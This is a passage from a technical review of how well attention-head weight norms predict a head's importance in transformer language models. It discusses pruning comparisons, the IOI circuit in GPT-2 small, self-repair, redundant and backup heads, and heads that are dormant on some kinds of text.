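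The gradient score wasn't reliable either. Removing half the heads from RoBERTa-large gave a perplexity of 13,485 when the gradient score chose the heads, compared with 45.8 for the outlier score. On Mistral-7B, using the gradient score to remove 12.5% of heads gave a perplexity of 93.6, but removing 25% gave only 13.3. The larger set should contain the smaller one, so removing another 128 heads seems to have undone most of the increase in perplexity. This could be an odd interaction between heads or an error, and either is a reason not to read much into single results. All the experiments used one random seed.

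The table also has no row for random removal. Wanda-Head's perplexity of 1,608 on LLaMA-3-8B, with only an eighth of the heads removed, could be worse than random removal would give. If so, beating Wanda-Head is weak evidence that a score ranks heads well. A plausible score can do worse than chance, as the raw norm did on BERT.

In some ways, though, the comparison disadvantaged the outlier score. The other methods drew their samples from the training part of WikiText-2, so their samples closely resembled the test text. The outlier score needs no text, takes seconds, and works even on a machine that can't run the model. For anyone who can run the model, this saves only a modest amount of data and time. Wanda-Head and SparseGPT-Head used 64 samples of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 tokens, and the gradient score used half as many.

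Choosing the threshold $z$ also requires measuring the pruned model's loss on some text, because there is no known way to predict the best value from the weights. With half the heads removed, raising $z$ from 2 to 2.5 lowered LLaMA-3-8B's perplexity from 7,227 to 283 but raised Mistral-7B's from 1,072 to 2,479. With a quarter removed, lowering $z$ to 1.5 reduced Mistral-7B's perplexity from 121 to 40 but increased LLaMA-3-8B's from 41 to 55.

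Pruning methods that give similar perplexities can affect task performance differently. With half of RoBERTa-large's heads removed, perplexity was 45.8 using the outlier score and 42.2 using SparseGPT-Head. When Dewage and colleagues fine-tuned the model to recognise paraphrases and then pruned it, the model pruned with SparseGPT-Head kept an F1 score of 81.4, while the one pruned by the outlier score collapsed.

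### Pruning GPT-2 by query norm

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* that heads with small norms were more dispensable in GPT-2 small. They removed the heads with the smallest query weights and compared the result with removing heads at random. The table gives perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and accuracy on the IOI and greater-than tasks.

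| Heads removed | Perplexity | IOI accuracy | Greater-than accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 94.8% | 94.0% |
| 30%, smallest query norms | 23.4 | 51.4% | 66.1% |
| 30%, random | 140.1 | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| 50%, smallest query norms | 41.2 | 45.7% | 53.5% |
| 50%, random | 140.7 | 31.0% | 1.0% |
| 70%, smallest query norms | 83.8 | 47.9% | 17.7% |
| 70%, random | 538.4 | 41.6% | 8.2% |

Removing the 30% of heads with the smallest query norms raised the loss by 0.71 nats, compared with 2.50 for random heads. Choosing heads by norm also worked better than choosing them at random on both tasks at every level.

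However, the two methods removed heads from different layers. Norm-based removal ranked heads across the whole model, while random removal took the same share from each layer. By the time half the heads were gone, norm-based removal had taken out all 13 name movers, negative name movers and backup name movers, which are in the last three layers. A random half of the model's heads would include all 13 about once in 15,000 tries, so query norms must tend to be small in late layers. The early layers changed very little under norm-based removal. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured the similarity between the pruned and intact models' representations, where 1 means they match, and found 0.998 for the first four layers, against 0.987 for random removal.

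Every later layer builds on the early ones, so sparing them could explain much of the advantage in perplexity. A fairer control would remove random heads but take as many from each layer as the norm ranking did, like the layer-matched controls in Huang's study. Several random draws would also help, because the single draw gave almost the same perplexity at 30% and 50%. This suggests that a few heads caused most of the increase in perplexity and that another draw might have missed them.

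The small query norms in late layers may partly be an artefact, because Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't fold LayerNorm's gain into the weights.

A query norm also differs from the norm of $W_O$ or the OV matrix. In GPT-2 small, the score that determines how much position $i$ attends to position $j$ is $q_i \cdot k_j / 8$, where $q_i$ is the query vector and $k_j$ the key vector. Larger query weights can make these scores differ more and the attention sharper, but they don't affect what the head writes about a token it attends to. Query norms also have a rescaling problem like that of $W_O$, because the query weights can be scaled up and the key weights scaled down to match without changing the scores. The experiment therefore supports some kind of weights-only ranking, but not a ranking by output weights.

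### What the query-norm ranking did to the IOI circuit

An IOI accuracy of 51.4% is about what guessing between the two names would give. The 43 heads removed at the 30% level included 10 of the circuit's 26 heads. A random choice of 43 would include about 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so the ranking was no better than chance at keeping the circuit's heads and may have been slightly worse.

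Both negative name movers were among the 10. Mean-ablating one of them, head 10.7, barely raises the loss on general text, so a ranking by mean-ablation loss might not have placed it near the top either.

The name movers 9.6 and 9.9 survived, and 9.9 still attended mostly to the right name (54% of its attention, against 8% for the wrong name). But the combined direct effect on the logit difference fell to 9% of its original value for the name movers and 18% for the S-inhibition heads. Counting the surviving circuit heads therefore understates the damage, because those heads also depend on the lost ones.

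Perplexity on children's stories barely depends on whether the model can do IOI. Using the query-norm ranking doubled the perplexity, which is serious but leaves a working language model, and reduced IOI accuracy to chance. A ranking computed from the weights alone cannot account for which task an engineer wants to keep.

### How a head with a small norm can matter

A small norm limits what a head can write, but often only loosely. The limit derived earlier allows a head in GPT-2 small whose largest singular value is 0.5 to write a vector of length up to 14, apart from the constant. How close it gets depends on what the head attends to and which direction its output takes.

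Sharp attention can make up for small weights. Suppose one head has an OV norm of 8 and spreads its attention evenly over 16 tokens whose vectors are roughly at right angles to each other. It typically writes a vector of length 2. A second head has an OV norm of 4 but attends to a single token, so it writes a vector of length 4.

Some evidence suggests that sharply attending heads matter more than average. In another baseline, Choi and colleagues removed the heads with the most concentrated attention first. Removing 10% of heads this way did no more harm than random removal. At 30%, the average GLUE score was 73.6, compared with 79.6 for random removal, and at 50% it was 66.4, compared with 69.8. They also found heads in a sentiment classifier that attended strongly to words expressing an opinion but had low gate scores, and removing those heads coincided with a sharp drop in accuracy.

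Their method therefore adds a bonus to a head's gate score for sharp attention. With half the heads removed, the bonus raised the average GLUE score from 79.5 to 81.4, although they tuned its size for each task and pruning level. Sharpness alone is a poor guide, because a head that attends only to an attention sink is as sharp as one that attends only to "Mary".

The direction of the output can matter even more than its length. Take a head that writes a vector $h$ straight to the logits, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the unembedding vectors of two candidate tokens. The head changes the difference between their logits by

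$$\frac{h\cdot(u_a-u_b)}{\sigma} = \frac{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_a-u_b\rVert\cos\theta}{\sigma}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $u_a - u_b$, and $\sigma$ is the final LayerNorm's divisor. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A head whose output has a cosine of 0.5 with the useful direction therefore has about 14 times as much effect on this choice as a head that writes an equally long vector in a random direction. The well-aligned head could have a tenth of the other's norm and still affect the choice more.

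A head may also have a small norm because the model rarely needs it. Weight decay shrinks its weights at every training step, but gradients from the head's task push them back up only when that task appears in the training data. Suppose such a head lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in a thousand. Mean-ablating it raises the average loss on general text by only 0.002 nats, so mean-ablation will also rank it low unless the evaluation text contains enough of the right examples. The two tests can therefore agree and both be misleading.

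How much a small-norm head matters also depends on which other heads remain. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, argue that importance scores computed once become outdated as pruning proceeds. They score each head by the size of the gradients of its query, key and value weights, remove the lowest-scoring head, and recompute all the scores. One BERT model pruned this way had an accuracy of 90.1% with about a fifth of its heads remaining, compared with 96.8% for the intact model. Recomputing weight norms wouldn't help, because removing one head doesn't change the weights of the others unless the model is retrained.

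### Comparing heads within one layer

Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, compared $W_O$ norms with ablation effects one head at a time in a language model layer reused for robot control. Bektursun took the layer from Google's Gemma 4 31B, kept its weights fixed, and trained new components around it to control a simulated robot moving cubes. The robot succeeded in 63.3% of attempts. Zeroing one of the layer's 32 heads lowered this by 25.9 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 20.4 between heads.

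Bektursun then tried to predict these drops from four properties of each head: its $W_O$ norm, its average output norm, how much its output norm varied, and how strongly it attended to matching words in English text. Together they explained 15% of the variance, and none was significant on its own in the joint model. The $W_O$ norm had a p-value of 0.75.

Even 15% overstates the result. With 32 heads, four columns of random numbers would explain $4/31 \approx 13\%$ of the variance on average. After the usual correction for the number of predictors, the 15% drops to about 2%. Measurement noise can't be the main reason the norms predict so little. A success rate based on 30 attempts has a standard error of about 9 points, less than half the spread between heads, so the heads really did differ in importance.

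A second analysis in the same study is more favourable to norms. Head 28 had attracted attention because it attends strongly to matching words, and zeroing it lowered the success rate by 53.3 points. This was 3.2 times the drop for a control head that rarely attends to matching words, which suggested that head 28 had a special role. Other comparison heads gave different ratios:

| Comparison heads | Average drop (points) | Head 28's drop relative to theirs |
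|---|---|---|
| Original control head | 16.7 | 3.2 |
| Three with the most similar output norms | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Three with the most similar $W_O$ norms | 45.6 | 1.2 |

Heads with a similar $W_O$ norm were nearly as important as head 28, and Bektursun concludes that the norm partly predicts the effect of ablation. But the evidence comes from only three heads. Zeroing two of them lowered the success rate by 56.7 and 60.0 points, which leaves a drop of only about 20 points for the third, or about a third of the others' effect despite a nearly equal norm. The average for the three is also only 1.7 standard errors above what three randomly chosen heads from the layer would give.

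The comparison is still a useful warning that a head can stand out against one arbitrary control without standing out among heads with similar weights. Anyone who claims that a head matters because of what it attends to should check whether other heads with similar $W_O$ norms matter as much.

### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments compares $W_O$ norms with mean-ablation loss head by head, so the evidence on how well the two agree is indirect. The pruning studies remove many heads at once and use norms of different matrices. The Gemma experiment uses the $W_O$ norm on single heads, but it zeroes the heads instead of mean-ablating them and measures a robot's success rate instead of loss.

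A direct test in GPT-2 small would take little compute. One would measure the OV norm of each of the 144 heads, with LayerNorm's gain folded in, and the change in loss when each head is mean-ablated on general text. One could then compute the rank correlation between the two measures across the 12 heads in each layer and average it over the 12 layers, which keeps differences between layers out of the result. Comparing this average with the rank correlation over all 144 heads would show how much those differences raise or lower the correlation.

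If norms and loss changes were unrelated, the rank correlation in a single layer would have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{11} \approx 0.30$, so one layer is weak evidence. The average over 12 layers would have a standard deviation of about 0.09, small enough to detect an average correlation of 0.2. But a correlation that weak would hardly help in choosing heads, because a head's rank by norm would account for only about 4% of the variance in its rank by loss change.

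## Heads that matter although removing them changes little

Mean-ablation can miss a useful head. Another head may compensate for its removal, the head may lower the loss on some tokens and raise it about as much on others, or the test text may lack the passages the head responds to. A weight norm avoids these errors because it doesn't depend on the other heads or the text. When a head has a large norm but removing it barely changes the loss, the norm may be the better guide. But a useful head with a backup can have the same norm as a useless head, so telling them apart requires further tests.

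### Redundant heads

Suppose two heads both detect which of two equally common answers is right. Each writes +1 along the same direction of the residual stream for the first answer and −1 for the second. A later MLP layer clips the sum $s$ of the two signals to the range from −1 to 1, which takes only two neurons:

$$\mathrm{clip}(s) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) - 1$$

At full strength, the clipped signal puts the right answer's logit 4 above the wrong one's, and the loss is 0.018 nats. Mean-ablating either head changes the sum from ±2 to ±1, which the MLP layer clips to the same value as before, so the loss stays the same. Mean-ablating both heads removes the signal and raises the loss to $\ln 2$. The second row of the table covers the case with no MLP layer, where each head adds 4 to the logit difference directly.

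| Loss change (nats) | First head ablated | Second head ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later layer clips the sum | 0 | 0 | 0.675 |
| Both heads write straight to the logits | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.693 |

In the second row, one head is enough to make the model almost certain, so the other has little left to add. The check for redundancy is to ablate the heads together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects:

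$$I = \Delta L_{12} - \Delta L_1 - \Delta L_2$$

Here $I$ is 0.675 in the first case and 0.657 in the second. The logit difference distinguishes the two cases. When the heads write straight to the logits, their effects add exactly, so removing one head and then the other lowers the difference from 8 to 4 to 0. With clipping, it stays at 4 until both heads are removed.

Redundancy can change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M, a very small language model. Both heads attend to the words that show which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. At training step 2,000, zeroing both heads damaged the layer's representations much more than zeroing either one. By the last checkpoints, zeroing one particular head did nearly as much damage as zeroing both.

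GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still miss groups of three. It is more practical to look first for signs that later components respond to an ablation.

### Self-repair in layers and single heads

Each of the two heads above writes the same output whether or not the other is present. In real transformers, later components often change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of its effect, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in 2023 by replacing the output of one attention layer at a time. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 raise the predicted token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, so dropout can't explain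 the compensation.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads on ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data, and tested other model families too. Their definition is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the earlier example of a head that contributes 0.5, this gives 0.3.

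Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they showed no clear relation to how the logit changed when Rushing and Nanda ablated the head.

### How much LayerNorm contributes

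Part of this repair comes from the final LayerNorm. If ablation changes its divisor from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, the right token's logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Even a small change in the divisor can matter because the first term multiplies the whole logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by $0.3 - 0.51 = -0.21$. LayerNorm therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

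Rushing and Nanda measured LayerNorm's divisor for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. It shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean-ablation and all of them under zero-ablation. Across many layers, LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure, partly because they had to clip each token's share to between 0 and 100%.

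This kind of repair does much less for the loss than for the right token's logit, because LayerNorm rescales every logit. Suppose the strongest wrong token in the example has a logit of 14 and the head doesn't affect it directly. When the head is removed, rescaling raises that logit to 14.28, while the right token's logit falls from 15 to 14.79. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.51, losing 0.49 of the 0.5 that the head contributed. The change in loss would reflect nearly all of that contribution, so LayerNorm alone is unlikely to hide an important head from a mean-ablation test.

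### Components that stop opposing the head

In Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism, which they call anti-erasure, a small set of MLP neurons partly erases the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama 7B, the neuron that repaired the most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

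With anti-erasure, the head's net contribution was 0.3 before the ablation, and ablating it removed 0.3, so the small loss change isn't a false negative. The loss change understates what the head did in the intact model only when a backup starts doing the head's work after the ablation.

The IOI circuit has both negative name movers and backup heads. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the self-repair. These heads suppress "Mary" less once the name movers no longer predict it. The name movers' output normally makes the backup heads attend less to "Mary", and without that output they attend to the name and copy it.

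### Self-repair in newer models

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation generally comes from connections that already operate in the intact model. In its experiments, versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

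Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activations in steps. The "dose" $\lambda$ is 1 at the activation on the original statement, −1 at the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. At each dose they measured $E_r$, how much a later neuron or other direction $r$ supported the right verdict. Between −1 and 1, the results were close to a straight line:

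$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of them, so their support for the verdict grew as the original signal weakened. Support from a backup that switched on only after the signal failed would instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91.

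This approach also shows why the amount of self-repair depends on the replacement. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, replacing it with 2 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. Later components therefore respond to a strong signal for the wrong answer, not just to a missing signal.

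The experiment covers one task, and in these four models the ablated components were neurons, not heads. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. The slope alone can't show whether a head was opposing the name movers or backing them up, because a backup head whose helpful contribution grows as the name movers weaken also has a negative slope.

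Ahmad and colleagues found that changes in LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the four newer models. This is compatible with the earlier 30% because they measured a difference between logits, and rescaling affects a single logit much more than it affects that difference. Removing a head also tends to shrink the residual stream, while changing a neuron's activation may not.

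The weights partly predicted the size of the slopes. The slope tended to be steeper when the vector written by the original neuron more closely matched the weights through which a later component read the stream (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). A model's weights therefore do hold information about compensation, but it is in the match between two components, which the norm of a single head can't capture.

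Some cancellation also happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output on average pointed partly against the previous layer's, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a head in these models may therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, though the experiments didn't test single heads. This correction can't explain the IOI results, because GPT-2 didn't show the pattern.

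### Comparing direct and total loss changes

One can check a head for self-repair by measuring two loss changes on the same text. The total loss change is the usual mean-ablation result. To get the direct loss change, one runs the intact model to the end, subtracts the head's deviation $\delta$ from the final residual stream, and applies the final LayerNorm and unembedding. This keeps the outputs of later heads and MLP layers unchanged. If the direct loss change is 0.03 nats and the total is 0.01 nats, the later heads and MLP layers have offset 0.02 nats on balance.

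Both measurements let the final LayerNorm adjust, so the gap between them comes from the later layers. Fixing each later component in turn at its output from the unablated model, as in the earlier test for erasers, shows which ones are responsible.

This comparison works only for heads that affect the logits directly. It would miss compensation for an S-inhibition head, whose direct effect is small. It also can't distinguish a backup from an eraser, because both reduce the total effect. Ablating the two components together can distinguish them, as described earlier.

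### Finding backups by joint ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use joint ablation as a search method. On their IOI sentences, removing the three name movers lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

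The method starts with a set $S$ of heads already known to matter. For every other head $u$, it measures how much removing $u$ changes the logits when $S$ is present, and again when $S$ is gone. If $z_M$ stands for the logits with the heads in $M$ removed, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal E\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

The function $\mathcal E$ is the variance of the logit changes under the intact model's predicted probabilities, averaged over tokens. A head that is equally important with and without $S$ scores zero, while a backup head scores high because its effect grows when $S$ is removed.

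The second condition is essential because, as Gong and colleagues prove, a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing. No score based on these measurements can tell the two apart. Gong and colleagues then tested how well several scores separated the eight known backups from the other 133 candidates, using the area under the ROC curve, which would be 0.5 by chance.

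| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed. Holding LayerNorm's divisors fixed raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

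Gong and colleagues also checked that the backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57. The backups' direct contribution had grown by 1.11, so other components presumably made up for some of this second loss too.

Scoring all 141 candidates takes 284 evaluations of the model, far fewer than testing every pair. But the method requires knowing the first set of heads, and the evidence outside IOI is weaker. Across 12 tests on several known types of head, the scores' rank correlation with the measured repair averaged only 0.12. In eight models other than GPT-2, adding the heads the method found improved induction circuits more than adding random heads did, but it beat adding the next most induction-like heads in only five.

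### Benefits and costs that cancel in the average

A head can have a small average effect even when no other component compensates for its removal, because it helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Suppose head 10.7, the copy suppressor in GPT-2 small, lowers the logit of "love" by 1 after "All's fair in love and", reducing the word's probability from about 40% to 20%. Ablating the head would then raise the loss by 0.295 nats if another word comes next and lower it by 0.705 nats if "love" does.

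In similar contexts where the copied word comes next 20% of the time, the head lowers the average loss by 0.095 nats. When the word comes next 29.5% of the time, ablating the head leaves the average loss unchanged, but it still changes the loss on individual tokens, with a mean absolute change of 0.42 nats.

McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions that account for half of the head's benefit, and found copy suppression in 80% of cases. In one case, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the model predicts another "Adobe", and the head lowers the logit for "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

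Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss came from its direct path to the logits, but it also influences later components. Head 11.10, one of these, also suppresses words that the model is about to copy, though less once 10.7 has lowered their logits. When McDougall and colleagues removed 10.7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect, the loss rose. Up to half of that rise came through 11.10, which probably suppressed the same words again. If both heads are ablated, 11.10 can't compensate for the loss of 10.7.

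Recording the loss change at every token and totaling the rises and falls separately can reveal such effects. Large totals that nearly cancel mean that the head changes many predictions. They don't prove that it does anything useful, because a head that added random noise to the logits would also help on some tokens by luck. The next step is to look for a pattern in the tokens where the head helps and to describe it without referring to the token that came next. McDougall and colleagues' criteria for copy suppression meet this condition, since they require that the model already predicts a word from earlier in the text, that the head attends to that word, and that the head lowers its logit. If ablating the head also raises the average loss where the pattern occurs in new text, luck is an unlikely explanation.

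### Heads that are active only on some text

An ablation test can make a head look useless, whatever its weight norm, if the test text doesn't activate it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes head 16.25 of Llama-2-7B, which attends mostly to the start token and outputs almost nothing on Wikipedia articles, but attends to other tokens on code from GitHub. Zeroing the head barely changes the loss on Wikipedia text but raises it on code.

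A toy model in the same study shows how a head can switch between the two states. In the model's training text, each character usually depended only on the one before it, but after any of three common trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to that character at triggers and used the start token as an attention sink everywhere else.

Testing on mixed text makes it less likely that a head that matters only for some kinds of text will be missed, but it can still happen, because even a large effect on a rare kind of text barely changes the average loss. It is better to report the loss change separately for prose, code, mathematics and any other kind of text the model will process. The head's output should still be replaced with its mean over the whole mixture.

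Ablating every head on every dataset takes many runs. Researchers can instead run the intact model once per dataset, record how far each head's output typically lies from its overall average, and ablate only the heads for which this distance is much larger on one dataset than on the others. Even a broad set of texts can miss a rare use of a head, so a loss change near zero is evidence only about the kinds of text tested.

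### Does a head matter if the model can do without it?

If the model fully compensates for the loss of a head, one could argue that the head doesn't matter for the model's behaviour, whatever it did before. Rushing and Nanda leave this question open. The problem is usually milder because self-repair is incomplete. They also point out that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate usually leaves the important ones near the top of the ranking. Heads close to a cutoff can still end up on the wrong side of it.

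The objection is correct for the loss on general text as long as one deletes only that head. An engineer can remove either of the two redundant heads in the first example without raising the loss. But pruning usually removes many heads at once, and a ranking based on single ablations would put both heads at the bottom. After deleting one, the engineer has to measure the other again before deleting it.

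The same applies to whether a task needs the head. But the objection fails when the question is how the intact model produces its answer, because an explanation of IOI that left out the name movers would be wrong.

A fully compensated head can also affect behaviour when its output is wrong instead of missing. In the clipping example, mean-ablating one head doesn't raise the loss, but resampling its output gives it the wrong sign half the time. When the sign is wrong, the two heads' signals cancel, which raises the average loss by 0.34 nats. By Li and Janson's definition, this damage is spoofing rather than lost information, so it doesn't make the head necessary. But it shows that the model still uses the head's output, and that an error in one head can spoil the answer even when the other head's output is correct.
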